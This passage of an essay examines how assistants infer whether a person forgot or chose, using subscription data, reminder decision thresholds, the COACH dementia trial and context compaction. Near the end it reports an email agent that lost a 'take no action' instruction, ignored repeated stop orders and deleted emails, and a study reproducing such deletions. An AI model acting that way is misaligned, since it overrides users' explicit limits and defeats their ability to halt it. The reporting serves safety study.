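A forgotten option affects a person's choice no more than one she never noticed. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she overlooks the cheaper ones. The obvious test of whether she likes the packaging would be to show her both packets and ask her to choose.

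Something close to this test happens when a bank replaces a customer's payment card. A subscription normally continues if she does nothing, but after her card changes, it typically stops unless she enters the new details.

Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied such replacements using records from a large US payment network. They followed hundreds of thousands of subscriptions to ten services for about two years each. On average, 2% of a service's original subscribers left in an ordinary month, compared with 8% a month around the time of a card replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its previous level on the new cards, which suggests that people hadn't moved their spending to another account.

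Many people had therefore been paying for services that they gave up when they had to make a fresh choice. To explain why they hadn't cancelled sooner, Einav and colleagues fitted two models. In one, all subscribers consider cancelling when their card changes, but in an ordinary month each does so only with some probability. The estimated probability averaged 0.18 across the services and ranged from 0.04 to 0.50. At 0.18, a subscriber considers cancelling about twice a year.

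In the other model, subscribers reconsider their subscription every month but keep a service they don't quite want because cancelling is a nuisance. After a card replacement, renewing becomes the nuisance instead. The two models fitted about equally well for half of the services, and the inattention model fitted slightly better for the rest. Einav and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between the two explanations, though they suspect inattention matters more. They cite a survey in which nearly 90% of people underestimated what they spent on subscriptions.

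This is the identifiability problem in a very large dataset. A fresh choice is clearer evidence of what people want than months of inaction, but it doesn't show whether they had failed to act earlier because they forgot.

With the new card, doing nothing also ends the service instead of continuing it. If the Monday user types in her new card number, she almost certainly wants to keep the service. If she lets it stop, she may have wanted to cancel, or she may have missed the email about a failed payment. The inattention model excludes missed emails by assuming that everyone pays attention when their card changes. Of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more, about 20% later returned, and some of those people may never have meant to leave.

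### Reminders as probes

Instead of waiting for a card to expire, an observer can use a *probe*, an intervention that lets the observer distinguish a lapse from a choice by how the person responds. The simplest probe is a reminder.

After the Monday user had gone a week without visiting, the observer who allowed for forgetting put the probability that she wanted to cancel at 0.61. An assistant then reminds her that she started to cancel and never finished. We assume that she sees the reminder and that it restores her memory. She then cancels within a week with probability 0.9 if she wants to cancel, and 0.05 if she wants to keep the subscription. The second probability is above zero because she might misread the reminder or cancel by accident.

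If she cancels, the probability that she wanted to is

(0.61 × 0.9) / (0.61 × 0.9 + 0.39 × 0.05) ≈ 0.97

If she does nothing, it is

(0.61 × 0.1) / (0.61 × 0.1 + 0.39 × 0.95) ≈ 0.14

These numbers depend on the assumptions about the reminder.

| What the observer assumes | Wanted to cancel, if she cancels | Wanted to cancel, if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| She saw the reminder and it restored her memory | 0.97 | 0.14 |
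| There is an even chance that she saw it | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| She did not see it | Does not arise | 0.61 |
| A third of those who want to cancel are putting it off | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| It persuades some people who wanted to keep the service | 0.83 | 0.18 |

The rows about seeing the reminder are based on the assumption that nobody cancels that week without seeing it. An unseen reminder therefore leaves the probability at 0.61, and an observer who mistakenly believes she saw it will wrongly conclude that she changed her mind. Checking whether she opened the message would help prevent this error.

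The row about putting it off uses an assumed 30% chance that procrastinators cancel after a reminder. The chance is low because they haven't forgotten, so a reminder gives them little new information. Biechy and colleagues make the general point that a probe is useful only if the people it is meant to distinguish respond to it differently. In their probe, the observer forces a user's favourite option to fail repeatedly. An accurate user soon gives the option up, while a user with confirmation bias discounts the failures and keeps choosing it, which exposes the bias. But the probe can't expose a user who overlooks half of her successes, because she sees failures as accurately as an accurate user does.

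### Did the reminder create the wish?

The last row of the table shows the case where the reminder makes 30% of the users who wanted to keep the service cancel it, perhaps by mentioning the annual cost. If a user cancels after this reminder, she wants to cancel now, but the observer should be less confident that she wanted to before she saw it.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a more worrying version of this, in which a program shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the product. One explanation is that a buyer rationally pursues what she wants, and that she wants the product whenever she has seen the advertisement. Another is that her wants never changed and the advertisement overrode them. Both explanations fit everything she does, so calling it manipulation requires a judgment about which wants are really hers.

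Careful wording can reduce a reminder's influence on the user's choice. "You started cancelling on Monday. Do you want to finish, or keep the subscription?" pushes her less than a message about how much money she is wasting. An experimenter could also randomise the wording. If the message about money led to many more cancellations than the neutral one, some of those cancellations would be due to persuasion.

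*Deadlines and Cognitive Limitations* (Altmann, Traxler and Weinschenk, 2017) reports that reminders in an earlier trial at a dental clinic led more patients to have check-ups, but the wording of the reminders made little difference. This suggests forgetting more than persuasion, although a reminder could persuade people just by showing that the clinic thinks a check-up matters.

### Deadlines at the dentist

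Altmann and colleagues also used the clinic to test whether deadlines affect people as they would if everyone had a perfect memory. Patients received a postcard asking them to call for an appointment. They were offered a reward for calling, with a randomly assigned deadline of one week, three weeks or none. The study and a smaller follow-up experiment covered about 3,600 cases.

A patient with a perfect memory might wait for a convenient day to call. As a deadline approaches, she has fewer chances left, so the probability that she calls on a given day, if she hasn't already, should rise. Without a deadline, that probability should stay constant. In the experiment, it fell over time, or fell and then rose again. With the same number of days left, patients who had been given longer deadlines were also less likely to call, as one would expect if more of them had forgotten by then.

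Differences between patients could produce some of this pattern. Suppose half of them call with probability 0.4 each week and the other half with probability 0.05, and nobody forgets. Patients who are more likely to call tend to do so earlier, so the proportion of remaining patients who call falls from 22.5% in the first week to about 15% in the third. Altmann and colleagues checked this by separating patients who seemed likely to respond quickly from those who didn't. They found no steady rise towards the deadline in either group, but they couldn't rule out further differences within the groups.

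Another result is harder to explain this way. After 100 days, the share of patients who had made an appointment was about 10% higher with a deadline than without one. Random assignment should have given each group a similar mix of patients, and people with perfect memories shouldn't do worse for having more time. Forgetting explains the result well, since a deadline gets people to call while they still remember the postcard. Procrastination might also explain some of it.

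Experiments like this can reveal more about a group than about any one patient. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) shows when researchers can recover the mix of types in a population from its choices. Suppose that after a reminder, 90% of subscribers who want to cancel do so, and so do 5% of those who don't. If 56% of a group cancel, then 60% of the group wanted to. With several choices from each person, researchers can often estimate the 90% and the 5% as well. An assistant could start by assuming a 60% chance that a new user wants to cancel, but it would still need her own response to know which type she was.

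### Reminders people set for themselves

A note saying "cancel streaming!" is better evidence than any click the Monday user made. It shows that she wanted to cancel and thought she might forget. Suppose 30% of people who wanted to cancel would write such a note when the phone rang, but only 1% of people who were just looking around would. The note would then raise the observer's Monday estimate that she wanted to cancel from 0.7 to 0.99.

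Setting a reminder makes sense if

F × U > c

where F is how much she expects the reminder to reduce her chance of forgetting, U is the value of getting the task done, and c is the effort of setting it. The note doesn't show whether F or U is large. A reminder is worth five points to someone who expects it to cut her risk of forgetting by half on a task worth ten, and also to someone who expects it to cut the risk by a tenth on a task worth fifty.

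*The Cost of Keeping Track* (Haushofer, 2015) bases a theory of impatience on similar reasoning. In one example, a cheque is worth 100 points today. Ordinary impatience would reduce its value to 90 if it came in two weeks, and the cost of keeping track of it would take off another 20, leaving 70. An observer who ignores that cost will greatly overestimate the person's impatience. A reminder can remove the cost, so she should be willing to pay for one. Her willingness to pay is evidence that she wanted the money now partly because she worried about forgetting.

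Psychologists call the use of notes, alarms and other external reminders *intention offloading*. In experiments by Sam Gilbert, people dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box on a screen, but had to remember to drag a few to a different side. They could remind themselves by moving those circles next to the correct side at the start. People did this more often when they had more to remember or faced interruptions, so they seemed to be responding to the risk of forgetting.

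People don't always judge their risk of forgetting well. In a 2020 study, Gilbert and colleagues let people choose between earning full points from memory and fewer points with reminders. People chose reminders more often than was best for their scores, and underconfidence in their own memory helped explain why. A self-set reminder therefore shows how much someone expects to forget, which may differ from how much they actually forget. The opposite error matters too, since Ericson's overconfident procrastinators see no need for a reminder.

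### Does forgetting express an attitude?

Some writers have held that lapses are evidence of what people want. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901), Sigmund Freud argued that people forget their intentions because of a counter-will, an opposing wish they may not admit to themselves. He observed that a lover who misses a rendezvous can't excuse himself by saying he forgot. Freud also noticed that the house calls he forgot were those to colleagues and to patients he treated for free.

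Angela Smith defends a more moderate view in *Responsibility for Attitudes* (2005), which begins with her forgetting a close friend's birthday. She never chose to forget it, but she argues that if we judge something important, that judgment should influence what we notice and remember. Her friend could therefore reasonably take the lapse as a sign of how much the friendship mattered to Smith, and Smith owed her friend an apology.

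In *Slips* (2013), Santiago Amaya treats such errors as failures of performance. A person can have the right values, form the right intention and be able to carry it out, yet do something else. On this account, the error may reveal nothing about her values.

The last-step experiments favour Amaya. Fifteen seconds of adding numbers is unlikely to have given students a hidden wish not to complete a ship order. A counter-will should also survive a reminder, but the red arrow prevented most of the errors. Freud could reply that these tasks meant nothing to the students, and that hidden motives matter more in love or in medicine. That may be true, but an observer who can always suppose a hidden motive can explain any omission, which is close to the absurd explanation that people want exactly what they do.

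Smith's view is more plausible if it applies to what people do before they forget. Someone who values a friendship can put her friend's birthday in her calendar, and she is likely to think about it more often as the date approaches. Experiments on value and memory also give Smith's view some support, but an earlier calculation showed that the effect is too small for a single lapse to be much evidence of how highly someone values a thing.

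A pattern of omissions can be more informative than a single one. If a friend remembers eleven people's birthdays every year but always forgets the twelfth person's, that person has better grounds for complaint than if the friend forgot all twelve. An assistant can make the same comparison across tasks. If the Monday user finishes most interrupted tasks within a day but has returned to the cancellation page three times without confirming, poor memory is an unlikely explanation.

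### Errors that turned out to be exploration

Research on animals gives reason to doubt that every error is a failure. In studies of perception, a *lapse* is a wrong answer to a question easy enough that the animal should have got it right. This differs from forgetting an intention, but researchers had long explained these lapses in a similar way, as inattention or clumsiness.

In *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (2021), Sashank Pisupati, Anne Churchland and colleagues tested that explanation on rats. The rats judged whether a series of flashes, clicks or both was fast or slow, and chose one of two sides to get a reward. When the researchers changed the reward on one side, only the lapses associated with that side changed. If the rats had been guessing because they weren't paying attention, lapses on both sides should have changed. The researchers concluded that the rats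 sometimes chose the less promising side to find out what reward it would give.

Some lapses can instead be explained by switches between strategies. Zoe Ashwood and colleagues (2022) found that mice doing a perceptual task switched between strategies that each lasted for tens to hundreds of trials. In one they relied closely on what they saw, and in others they favoured one side and made many more errors. A single error rate for a whole session could therefore hide long periods of careful work and long periods of bias.

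People also explore by leaving things undone. An employee might skip a weekly report to see whether anyone reads it. The Monday user might let her subscription run another month to find out whether she still watches anything. Her trace would again contain a few clicks on the cancellation page and then nothing, although she remembers the subscription and hasn't decided whether to keep it.

The rat experiment suggests testing this by changing the stakes. If the price went up, another month of exploring would cost more, so she should decide sooner. For this to work, she would have to hear about the new price, but the message announcing it would also remind her to cancel if she had forgotten.

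## When should an assistant remind, ask, act or stay silent?

After a week without a visit from the Monday user, an assistant that allows for forgetting estimates a 0.61 probability that she still wants to cancel. It could cancel for her, remind her, ask her what she wants or leave her alone. The best choice depends on that probability and on how much good or harm each option would do if she still wants to cancel and if she doesn't.

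*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) showed how software can decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. Its example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook. When someone opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to check her calendar or schedule a meeting. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the probability was low, LookOut did nothing. If it was high, LookOut filled in an appointment for her to check, and if it was in between, LookOut asked her.

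The rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, the average of its good and bad results weighted by how likely they are:

EU(option) = p × u(option, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(option, unwanted)

Here p is the probability that the person has the goal in question, and u is the value to her of each outcome. One option overtakes a more cautious one when p rises above

p* = L / (L + G)

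where G is what she gains from the bolder option if she has the goal, and L is what she loses from it if she doesn't.

Suppose silence is worth 0 points to the Monday user. A reminder is worth 5 points if she wants to cancel the service and -1 if she doesn't. Cancelling for her is worth 6 points if she wants it, because it also saves her the trouble, and -20 if she doesn't. If p is the probability that she wants to cancel, a reminder beats silence when p is above 1/6, or about 0.17. Cancelling beats a reminder only when p is above 0.95, because it gains her 1 more point than a reminder if she wants to cancel and loses her 19 more if she doesn't.

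| Probability that she wants to cancel | Silence | Reminder | Cancelling for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14, after she ignores a reminder she has seen | 0 | −0.2 | −16.4 |
| 0.61, after a week without a visit | 0 | 2.7 | −4.1 |
| 0.98, after the same week, if she left herself a note on Monday | 0 | 4.9 | 5.5 |

So the assistant should remind her at 0.61. If she sees the reminder and does nothing, it should stop.

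A rough estimate is enough here, since a reminder is the best of the three options at any probability between 0.17 and 0.95. Cancelling for her requires much more accuracy. If an assistant's estimate is 0.98 but only 90% of such people want to cancel, cancelling is worth 3.4 points on average and a reminder is worth 4.4.

Even an assistant with accurate probabilities would override some people's changes of mind. If it cancels for people at exactly 0.95, one in twenty loses a subscription she wanted and the other nineteen save a few clicks, which is an even trade in expected utility. Someone who thinks people's decisions about their own money should stand could reject that trade and forbid cancelling without permission at any probability. In this example the ban would lose little expected utility, because cancelling is never worth more than one point above a reminder.

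### What the reminder is for

A reminder is worth five points only if she has forgotten. If she wants to cancel and already remembers, a reminder is only a nuisance. In the earlier calculation, the probability that she wanted to cancel and had forgotten was 0.57, so a stricter estimate of the reminder's value is 5 × 0.57 − 0.43, or about 2.4 points, which is still well above zero.

An assistant that assumed perfect memory would never send a reminder to cancel, because it would expect everyone who wanted to cancel to be thinking of it already. The decision to send a reminder is where a model of forgetting most clearly changes what an assistant does. The assistant can send one without proof that the user forgot, as long as forgetting is likely enough to justify a small interruption.

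A reminder can be worth sending even at a low probability if staying silent would do a lot of harm. Horvitz notes that doing nothing can become more harmful when a user is short of time. If an annual charge is due tomorrow and a reminder would be worth 50 points to someone who wanted to avoid the charge, the threshold drops from 0.17 to about 0.02. The assistant that had stopped at a probability of 0.14 should then try once more.

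### Undoing and asking

The threshold for cancelling depends mostly on how easily she could reverse it. With the other numbers unchanged, cancelling is better than a reminder when p is above 1 − 1/L, where L is now the total loss from a wrong cancellation.

| If she wanted to keep the service | Cost of a wrong cancellation | Cancelling beats a reminder above |
|---|---|---|
| One click restores everything | 2 | 0.50 |
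| She has to sign up again | 5 | 0.80 |
| She also loses her viewing history | 20 | 0.95 |
| She loses a price that the service no longer offers | 100 | 0.99 |

If one click restored everything, cancelling would be slightly better than a reminder even at 0.61. But she can undo a cancellation only if she notices it in time. If there is an even chance that she does, and the loss is 2 points if she notices and 20 if she doesn't, the average loss is 11 points and the threshold goes back up to 0.91. She might also mean to restore the service and then forget.

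Horvitz treats asking as a separate option. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but less good than a wanted one. Suppose the assistant asks, "Shall I cancel it for you?" If she wants to cancel, asking gains 5.8 points, since she only has to say yes. If she doesn't, it loses 3 points, because she has to answer a question but can ignore a reminder. Silence is still best when the probability that she wants to cancel is below 0.17, and a reminder is best between 0.17 and 0.71. The assistant should ask between 0.71 and 0.99, and cancel without asking only above 0.99.

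Once the assistant can ask first, most of the cases for acting alone therefore disappear. Asking would also be the best choice for the user who left herself a note, at 5.6 points compared with 5.5 for cancelling. Acting without asking saves people almost no extra effort, because saying yes is so easy. It saves more on tasks that come up dozens of times a day, where even short questions become a burden, but the user can give permission in advance for all tasks of that kind.

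LookOut also did less when it was unsure. If it couldn't work out the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. The equivalent here is to open the last cancellation page and leave the final click to her. That saves her most of the work, shows her the best available memory cue, and cancels nothing without her.

### When one more reminder is too many

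The harm done by an unwanted message depends on what the person is doing. If the Monday user is giving a presentation, a pop-up about her streaming service might take 10 points off the outcome instead of 1. The threshold for a reminder is then 0.67, so at 0.61 the assistant should wait until she has finished. Horvitz studied this kind of timing by recording how long people read a message before opening their calendars. They took longer over longer messages, up to a limit, so LookOut delayed its offers to match. The paper describes no test of whether people found the offers helpful overall.

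Nagging is harder to handle because the rule judges each reminder separately. Suppose the user has a 50% chance of seeing each reminder. After one unanswered reminder, the probability that she wants to cancel falls from 0.61 to 0.47, which still justifies another. It falls to 0.33 after the second, 0.22 after the third and 0.14 after the fourth, when the assistant finally stops. If the assistant could tell that she had read the first reminder, it would have stopped after that one.

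The calculation also assumes that each reminder has an independent chance of reaching her. If all the reminders go to a folder she never opens, her silence isn't evidence of anything and further reminders are useless. The subscription is also only one of many things she has left unfinished. If the assistant sends fifty reminders because each has a small positive value, she may learn to dismiss them all unread, including the few that matter.

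A simple correction is to subtract points for the attention each reminder uses, whether or not it is welcome. Subtracting 1.5 points per reminder raises the threshold to 0.42, and the assistant stops after two. Nobody knows the right deduction for a particular person, but how often she dismisses reminders without reading them would give some indication. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. Many people could say that they want fewer interruptions, but few could say how many points to deduct for each one.

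Even welcome reminders can do harm. In Ericson's model, a procrastinator who can count on a later reminder has less reason to act now.

### An assistant that learned when to help

The rule compares options at a single moment. In a longer task, an assistant also has to decide whether to help now or later. Zhu and colleagues trained an assistant to make this decision using the forgetful simulated users described earlier, who look at an object in one room of a maze and must then walk to the arm with the matching object.

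At each step the assistant had three options:

- **Do nothing**, at no cost.
- **Give a memory hint**, which reminds the user of something she saw earlier, at a small cost.
- **Give an action hint**, which tells her the best next move, at a higher cost.

The assistant's reward was the user's reward minus a penalty for its hints. It could see the maze and the user's moves, but had to infer how forgetful she was and what she still remembered. It learned by trial and error which kind of help to give, and fixed rules then supplied the content of the hint.

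The assistant learned to treat users differently depending on their memory bound, θ.

| Chance of forgetting at each step | Help the assistant learned to give |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | Rarely any |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Many more memory hints and action hints |
| 0.9 to 1 | More direct action hints at critical moments |

Memory hints were also sensibly timed, tending to reach moderately forgetful users just before they had to choose an arm. In this model, a restored memory can be lost again in each round of forgetting, so a user with θ at 0.4 has a 36% chance of still remembering it two steps later, and one with θ at 0.9 has a 1% chance. Telling the second user what she saw helps little unless she can act on it at once, so it makes sense to tell her where to go instead.

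These results show that, at least in simulation, an assistant can use an estimate of someone's memory to decide what kind of help to give and when. Zhu and colleagues describe the assistant's hints but don't report how much sooner users reached the goal, or whether a simpler assistant that always gave a hint before the turn would have done as well.

The assumptions about users also made helping easier than it would be with real people. Simulated users always believed a memory hint and wrote it into their memories, but they followed an action hint only when they were uncertain what to do. A real person who trusted memory hints that much would be easy to mislead. If the Monday user had only been looking around and the assistant told her "you decided to cancel on Monday", she might mistake its guess for a decision she had made. "You opened the cancellation page on Monday and didn't confirm"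 is safer, because it describes only what she did.

The assistant could also see which arm held the reward, and the user always wanted to reach it, so every hint it gave was correct. The only questions were whether she needed the hint and whether it would help enough to justify giving it. With the subscription, the assistant doesn't know whether the user wants to cancel. It could safely give a memory hint, but an action hint such as "confirm the cancellation now" could push her towards something she had decided against.

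### Prompts at the sink

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) describes a trial of a similar assistant with people with severe memory problems at a care home in Toronto. COACH used a camera above a sink to track a person's hands and towel, and estimated which of five steps the person had completed and how responsive they were. It could then do nothing, give a spoken prompt, give a more specific one, add a video demonstration or call a caregiver. For example, "Can you turn the water on?" became "try turning the silver knobs."

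Six people with moderate or severe dementia washed their hands once each weekday for eight weeks. They had ten sessions with a caregiver's usual help, then ten with COACH, and then repeated both phases. The five people with moderate dementia completed an average of 4.4 steps without the caregiver's help when COACH was off and 4.9 when it was on. With COACH, their interactions with the caregiver fell from 1.7 per session to 0.6.

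The sixth person, who had severe dementia, went from completing 0.4 steps alone to completing 1.3, but needed the caregiver about as often as before. In the last ten sessions with COACH, she completed no steps in response to its 40 correct prompts.

The caregiver's behaviour may explain part of the improvement. In the ordinary sessions she stayed in the room and prompted people as she saw fit. In the COACH sessions she waited in the corridor and came in only when COACH called her or she thought she had to. Some people may have done more for themselves because nobody stepped in. The comparison would have been fairer if she had waited in the corridor in both kinds of session. *Use of the physical environment to support everyday activities*, a later systematic review, found only one other study of prompts like these, with eight participants.

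COACH's mistakes are informative about the cost of reminding people needlessly:

| | COACH prompted | COACH stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| The person had made an error | 147 | 18 |
| The person was doing fine | 152 | 433 |

COACH missed only 11% of errors, but slightly more than half of its prompts were unnecessary. Most of the unnecessary ones told people to use the soap, often after they had finished washing, because COACH's estimate of their progress gradually drifted back to the beginning. Mihailidis and colleagues observed that these false alarms irritated and confused people, and one participant told the machine to shut up. They also observed that confused people were less likely to finish, even if the next prompt was correct. An unnecessary reminder can therefore make later ones less useful, as well as annoying people.

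Missed errors annoyed people less, but people usually needed the caregiver's help to finish after one. Silence does more harm to someone with dementia than to the Monday user, which justifies a lower threshold for prompting.

Even in handwashing, it is hard to tell whether someone forgot a step or didn't want to do it. One participant in the COACH trial could wash her hands well but regularly left out the soap, which the trial counted as an error whatever the reason. She ignored COACH's prompts to use it and complied only when a human asked. If she had merely forgotten, the prompts should have helped. Perhaps she didn't realize the recorded voice was speaking to her, or perhaps she didn't want soap and used it only to be polite.

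The trial also bears on the worry that prompts make people dependent. Averaged over the five people with moderate dementia, the steps they completed alone were as follows:

| Ten sessions each | Steps completed alone, out of five |
|---|---|
| Before COACH | 4.3 |
| With COACH | 4.8 |
| Without COACH again | 4.5 |
| With COACH again | 5.0 |

The participants with dementia did worse when the researchers took COACH away, so in that sense they relied on it. But they did no worse than at the start of the study, so two weeks of prompts hadn't visibly weakened what they could do alone. Two weeks is too short to rule out a slower decline, which would be hard to attribute to COACH because dementia also causes decline.

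In someone with an ordinary memory, dependence on the assistant would probably show up as a change in habits. If the assistant always brings up unfinished tasks, the Monday user may stop writing herself notes. She would then have no reminder of tasks the assistant can't see, such as a promise she made over the phone. The assistant could also no longer use her notes as evidence of what she wants.

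### Catching people before they press send

The most familiar software for catching lapses is the attachment reminder in email programs such as Gmail and Outlook. If a message contains words like "I've attached" but has no file, the program prompts the sender to confirm before sending it.

By the reasoning above, a missing attachment is a nearly ideal case for a warning. The sender's words make it likely that she wants to include a file, she still has the message open, and she can dismiss a false alarm with one click. With the same values as for the subscription, the warning would be worthwhile even if only one in five of these senders had actually forgotten a file. The program needs no model of her memory because it only checks whether the text mentions a file when none is attached, so it can't help someone who forgot the file and didn't mention it.

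Few forgotten intentions leave such clear evidence, so some researchers have tried to estimate what a person has in mind from moment to moment. Kevin Pu and colleagues (2025) built ProMemAssist, a pair of smart glasses that models the wearer's working memory. The software represents what she has seen and heard as items that can displace or interfere with one another. Like LookOut, it weighs the value of a message against the disruption it would cause, but it also estimates how much she is already holding in mind.

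In a study with 12 people doing demanding tasks, ProMemAssist was more selective than an assistant based on a language model alone, and people engaged more with its messages. This is encouraging for the timing of prompts, although an assistant that simply interrupted less might have done as well. An assistant could use a model of working memory to judge that the phone call is a bad time to mention the subscription, but not to predict whether the user will still remember it on Thursday.

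### What developers ask of their models

Commercial assistants now run on general language models. Developers of these models publish documents describing how the models should behave, including how far they should go beyond what a person has asked for.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to consider the goals behind them, and to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. If a programmer wants one bug fixed, for example, Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. Reminding the Monday user differs from cancelling for her in the same way. The constitution also accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, and most people would presumably endorse relying on it for reminders about forgotten bills. Anthropic acknowledges that training is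 difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

OpenAI revised its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. A new subsection explains how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Monday's clicks and the week of silence after them are both context of this kind.

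In the version from the previous October, OpenAI (2025) told models to identify which of their actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This is close to checking whether a plausible change in p would change the decision. When p is 0.61, a reminder passes that check and a cancellation fails it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

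Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new criticism is that several considerations already settle the answers to many of the added examples, so those examples don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The abandoned cancellation would be a better test, because the evidence is weak either way.

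Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, the code ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model should fail at a task rather than work around the rules. This would favour leaving the subscription running over cancelling it without authority.

Anthropic's example separates pointing out a problem from fixing it, OpenAI puts more weight on inferring intentions from context, and Microsoft puts more on staying under human control. All three seem to favour a reminder or a question for the Monday user. But guidance to consider context doesn't specify how much a week of silence should count. An assistant that follows the guidance but assumes she remembers everything could still conclude that she has changed her mind, and never mention the subscription again.

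### A record of failing memory

An assistant that estimates how forgetful someone is will build up a record, over the years, of whether her memory is getting worse. The weekly quizzes described earlier could distinguish people with mild cognitive impairment from healthy people about as well as a standard screening test. COACH's designers wanted it to infer a user's level of dementia so that it could adapt to her. An employer or an insurer might want the same information about the Monday user, and so might a company that sells subscriptions, because it profits from customers who forget to cancel.

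The record could also be wrong. Suppose 2% of an assistant's users have an impairment, and the assistant flags 80% of them along with 20% of everyone else. Only about 8% of the people it flags would be impaired. The rest might be busy, short of sleep or looking after a new baby.

Some people would welcome an early warning of a problem because it would give them time to plan. That is a reason to let users ask for such an estimate, but not to make one as a by-product of reminding them about subscriptions. The subscription example also suggests that an assistant often doesn't need one. In that example, the probability that the user wanted to cancel was 0.69 if she was one of the more forgetful users and 0.48 if she wasn't. Both are well inside the range where a reminder is best, so an assistant that used the average for all users would also send one.

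A personal estimate is more useful when memory loss is severe, because it can determine whether someone needs a reminder or step-by-step instructions. In the COACH trial, the researchers explained the study to each participant's substitute decision maker, who then gave written consent.

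## What happens when the assistant forgets too?

An assistant that keeps track of what a person may have forgotten also loses information. Its language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a long session approaches that limit, the assistant replaces the history with something shorter, a step called *context compaction*. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes this step as either summarising the assistant's state or selecting part of it. After that, the model has only the shorter version of the history.

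Assistants can also save text outside the context window and search it later. The search usually turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then returns the passages closest to the current text. This works well when someone asks a question, but an assistant has to give reminders without being asked.

### "I'll keep it after all"

Suppose that on Thursday the Monday user writes to her assistant, "I'll keep it after all." A summary leaves this message out, and a later search for "streaming subscription" misses it because it mentions neither streaming nor a subscription. By the following Monday, the assistant has only a record of her clicks on the cancellation page and a week without a visit. It estimates a 0.61 probability that she wants to cancel and reminds her to finish cancelling. The assistant has assumed that she forgot to cancel, when in fact she decided to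 keep the subscription and the assistant forgot her message.

Modeling her forgetting made this error more likely. An assistant that assumed she remembered everything would have estimated the probability at 0.20, which is closer to the truth. The more forgetful an assistant assumes a person is, the more easily it can wrongly attribute the effects of its own missing memories to that person's forgetting.

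An unwanted reminder does little harm. But if she had also left herself a note on Monday, the estimate would be 0.98. In the earlier example, that was high enough for an assistant to cancel for her if it couldn't ask first. Here, it would be canceling four days after she told it not to.

In the reverse case, the assistant loses the original intention. Suppose the phone rings on Monday and she asks the assistant to remind her that evening to cancel. If it loses both this request and the record of her clicks, it sees only a subscriber who watches most evenings, so it doesn't remind her.

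She may also have made less effort to remember because she had asked the assistant to. Suppose her chance of forgetting is 0.6 without an assistant but 0.9 when she relies on one. If the assistant loses one request in ten, the chance that both of them forget is 0.09. If it loses eight in ten, the chance is 0.72, which is worse than having no assistant.

### The instruction an inbox agent lost

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, connected an autonomous agent called OpenClaw to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. She wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction," in an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his blog.

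She ordered it to stop three times within about two minutes, and it kept going. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying she ran to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the damage more cautiously, as an attempt to delete emails.

The diagnosis is Yue's own, but an experiment supports it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, gave a similar task, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to," to an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They compacted the history at 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), then sent a message such as "continue" that gave no permission to delete anything. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so in 30 of them afterwards.

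The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 and in 28 of the other 75. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary omitted the instruction and described the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, although the user had asked only for suggestions.

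In a broader test with three kinds of history, compaction methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions. Wang and colleagues had added the instructions to the histories, and two of the three kinds were unrelated sessions joined together, which may have made the instructions easier to lose. But in coding sessions where the instructions were part of the original request, no method kept more than 29%.

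### Knowing that a matter is closed

Keeping the text isn't always enough. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models give useful reminders that nobody has asked for. In one example, a user mentions putting a cello in the trunk of a taxi, talks about other things and later says he has arrived, at which point the model should remind him about the cello.

GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning effort, gave the reminder 98% of the time when one was due. In versions of the conversations where something said in the meantime had resolved the matter or made the reminder unnecessary, it correctly stayed silent only 44% of the time. The older GPT-4o gave 63% of the due reminders and correctly stayed silent 83% of the time. The conversations averaged about 2,500 tokens, so the resolution was still in the models' context. GPT-5.2 seems to have done well on the due reminders partly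 by reminding people too readily.

A benchmark from October 2026 separates the reasons for staying silent. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ProMemAgent*, introduce CPMBench, which contains 1,000 timelines of everyday life. Each has 200 events, described in terms of what a person sees and hears and the notifications on their phone. The person never states the intention outright. They might run out of oat milk and pass a grocery store days later. Each of the 250 scenarios has four variants, which would look like this for the subscription:

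| Variant | Subscription example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Intention open and actionable | She still wants to cancel and is at her laptop | Remind her |
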